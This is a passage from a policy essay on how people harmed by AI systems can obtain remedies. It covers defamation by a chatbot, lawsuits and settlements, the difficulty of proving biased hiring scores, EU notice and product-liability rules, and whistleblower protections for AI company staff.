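European data protection law may be more favourable to such claims. ChatGPT told a Norwegian man that he had murdered two of his children, mixing this with true details about his family. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*, noyb argues that a disclaimer does not release OpenAI from its duty of accuracy. noyb's position is the stronger one on the harm itself, because readers who are warned that a chatbot makes mistakes still don't know which statements are false.

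In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, a company that offers companion chatbots, agreed to settle several lawsuits brought by families of teenagers who harmed themselves. The terms are not public, so other families cannot use them to judge what a similar claim is worth.

The largest remedy went to authors. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, for copying about 500,000 books from pirate libraries. The authors did not have to use Claude or prove that its answers had harmed them. Copyright law set a fixed range of damages, and a list of books showed who could claim. There is no similar list of mothers whom a model has rated lower.

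People can also complain to regulators. The US advocacy group EPIC, for example, filed its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) asking the Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI. An investigation can stop a practice without compensating anyone.

### People who never used the model

A user harmed by a chatbot knows which one she was using and may have a record of the conversation. An applicant rejected after software scored her has neither advantage, so to get a remedy she would have to learn that the software was used, identify its vendor and developer, obtain the evidence, and show that the score affected the decision.

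The last step can be impossible for one person. Suppose the software rejects 20% of qualified mothers and 10% of other qualified applicants. Half of the rejected mothers would have been rejected without the bias, so the chance that bias caused any one mother's rejection is exactly 50%. If a court requires each claimant to show that bias more likely than not caused her rejection, every one of them could lose, even though the figures for the whole group would prove the discrimination.

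A lawsuit also costs too much for one person. A woman who lost $5,000 in wages will not spend $100,000 on lawyers and statisticians, but 10,000 such women together lost $50 million. The Guiding Principles list the lack of group claims among the barriers states should remove. In 2025, a US federal court allowed job applicants over 40 to pursue a group claim against Workday, whose software screens applications for many employers. That ruling was preliminary and concerned a vendor, so it leaves open whether the developer of an underlying model would be liable.

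Non-users have one advantage in the United States, where they can usually go straight to court because they have never accepted OpenAI's terms. Those terms require most American users to settle disputes through private arbitration and to give up class actions.

### Notice, evidence and shared responsibility

The most basic proposal is to tell people when AI has helped make a decision about them. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require this for high-risk systems and give people a right to an explanation from the deployer. The deployer will not have to name the developer of the underlying model. Adding that name and a reference number to the notice would take little effort and let a complaint reach the company that can fix the fault.

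OHCHR B-Tech's *Access to remedy and the technology sector* (2021) proposes a "remedy ecosystem", in which courts, regulators and companies' own processes support one another. For the applicant, this could mean complaining to the supermarket, which would have to pass the complaint to the vendor and the developer within a fixed time. If similar complaints arrived from other employers, the developer would see a pattern that a single supermarket could not see. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO cite Chatham House research that also recommends complaints processes designed for AI's ability to affect many people at once.

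Changing the rules on evidence would help those who do go to court. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume that its product is defective if the company does not comply. Victims can claim even if they did not use the product. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or breaches of privacy in themselves. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made other claims about AI easier to bring. The UN Working Group's idea of shifting the burden of proof to companies would fill much of that gap.

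### Whistleblowers

When victims cannot know that a model harmed them, an employee may be the only person who can tell them. For example, an engineer might see test results showing that a model gives mothers lower scores, and then see the company release it unchanged.

Contracts have stopped staff at AI companies from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after press reports.

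California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection from punishment covers only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who tests for hiring bias may not qualify. She would have to rely on general employment law, which protects reports of illegal discrimination but is less useful where the law is unclear. The confidential channels promised in the Paris Declaration are for concerns about "systemic risks", so they could exclude her too.

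The EU's whistleblower law protects a wider group. It applies to contractors and job applicants as well as employees, so a data labeller who works for a supplier could qualify. Since August 2026, the law has expressly covered reports of breaches of the AI Act.

A law that protected the engineer properly would cover severe harm to any human right and include contractors. It would also let her show confidential test results to a regulator without breaking her contract. Developers could reasonably object that staff might leak trade secrets or private conversations. The law could meet most of that concern by protecting disclosures to a regulator first, and to the press only if the regulator fails to act or the danger is urgent. The regulator would also need staff who understand discrimination, since an office set up to handle escaped models might not recognise why her test results matter.
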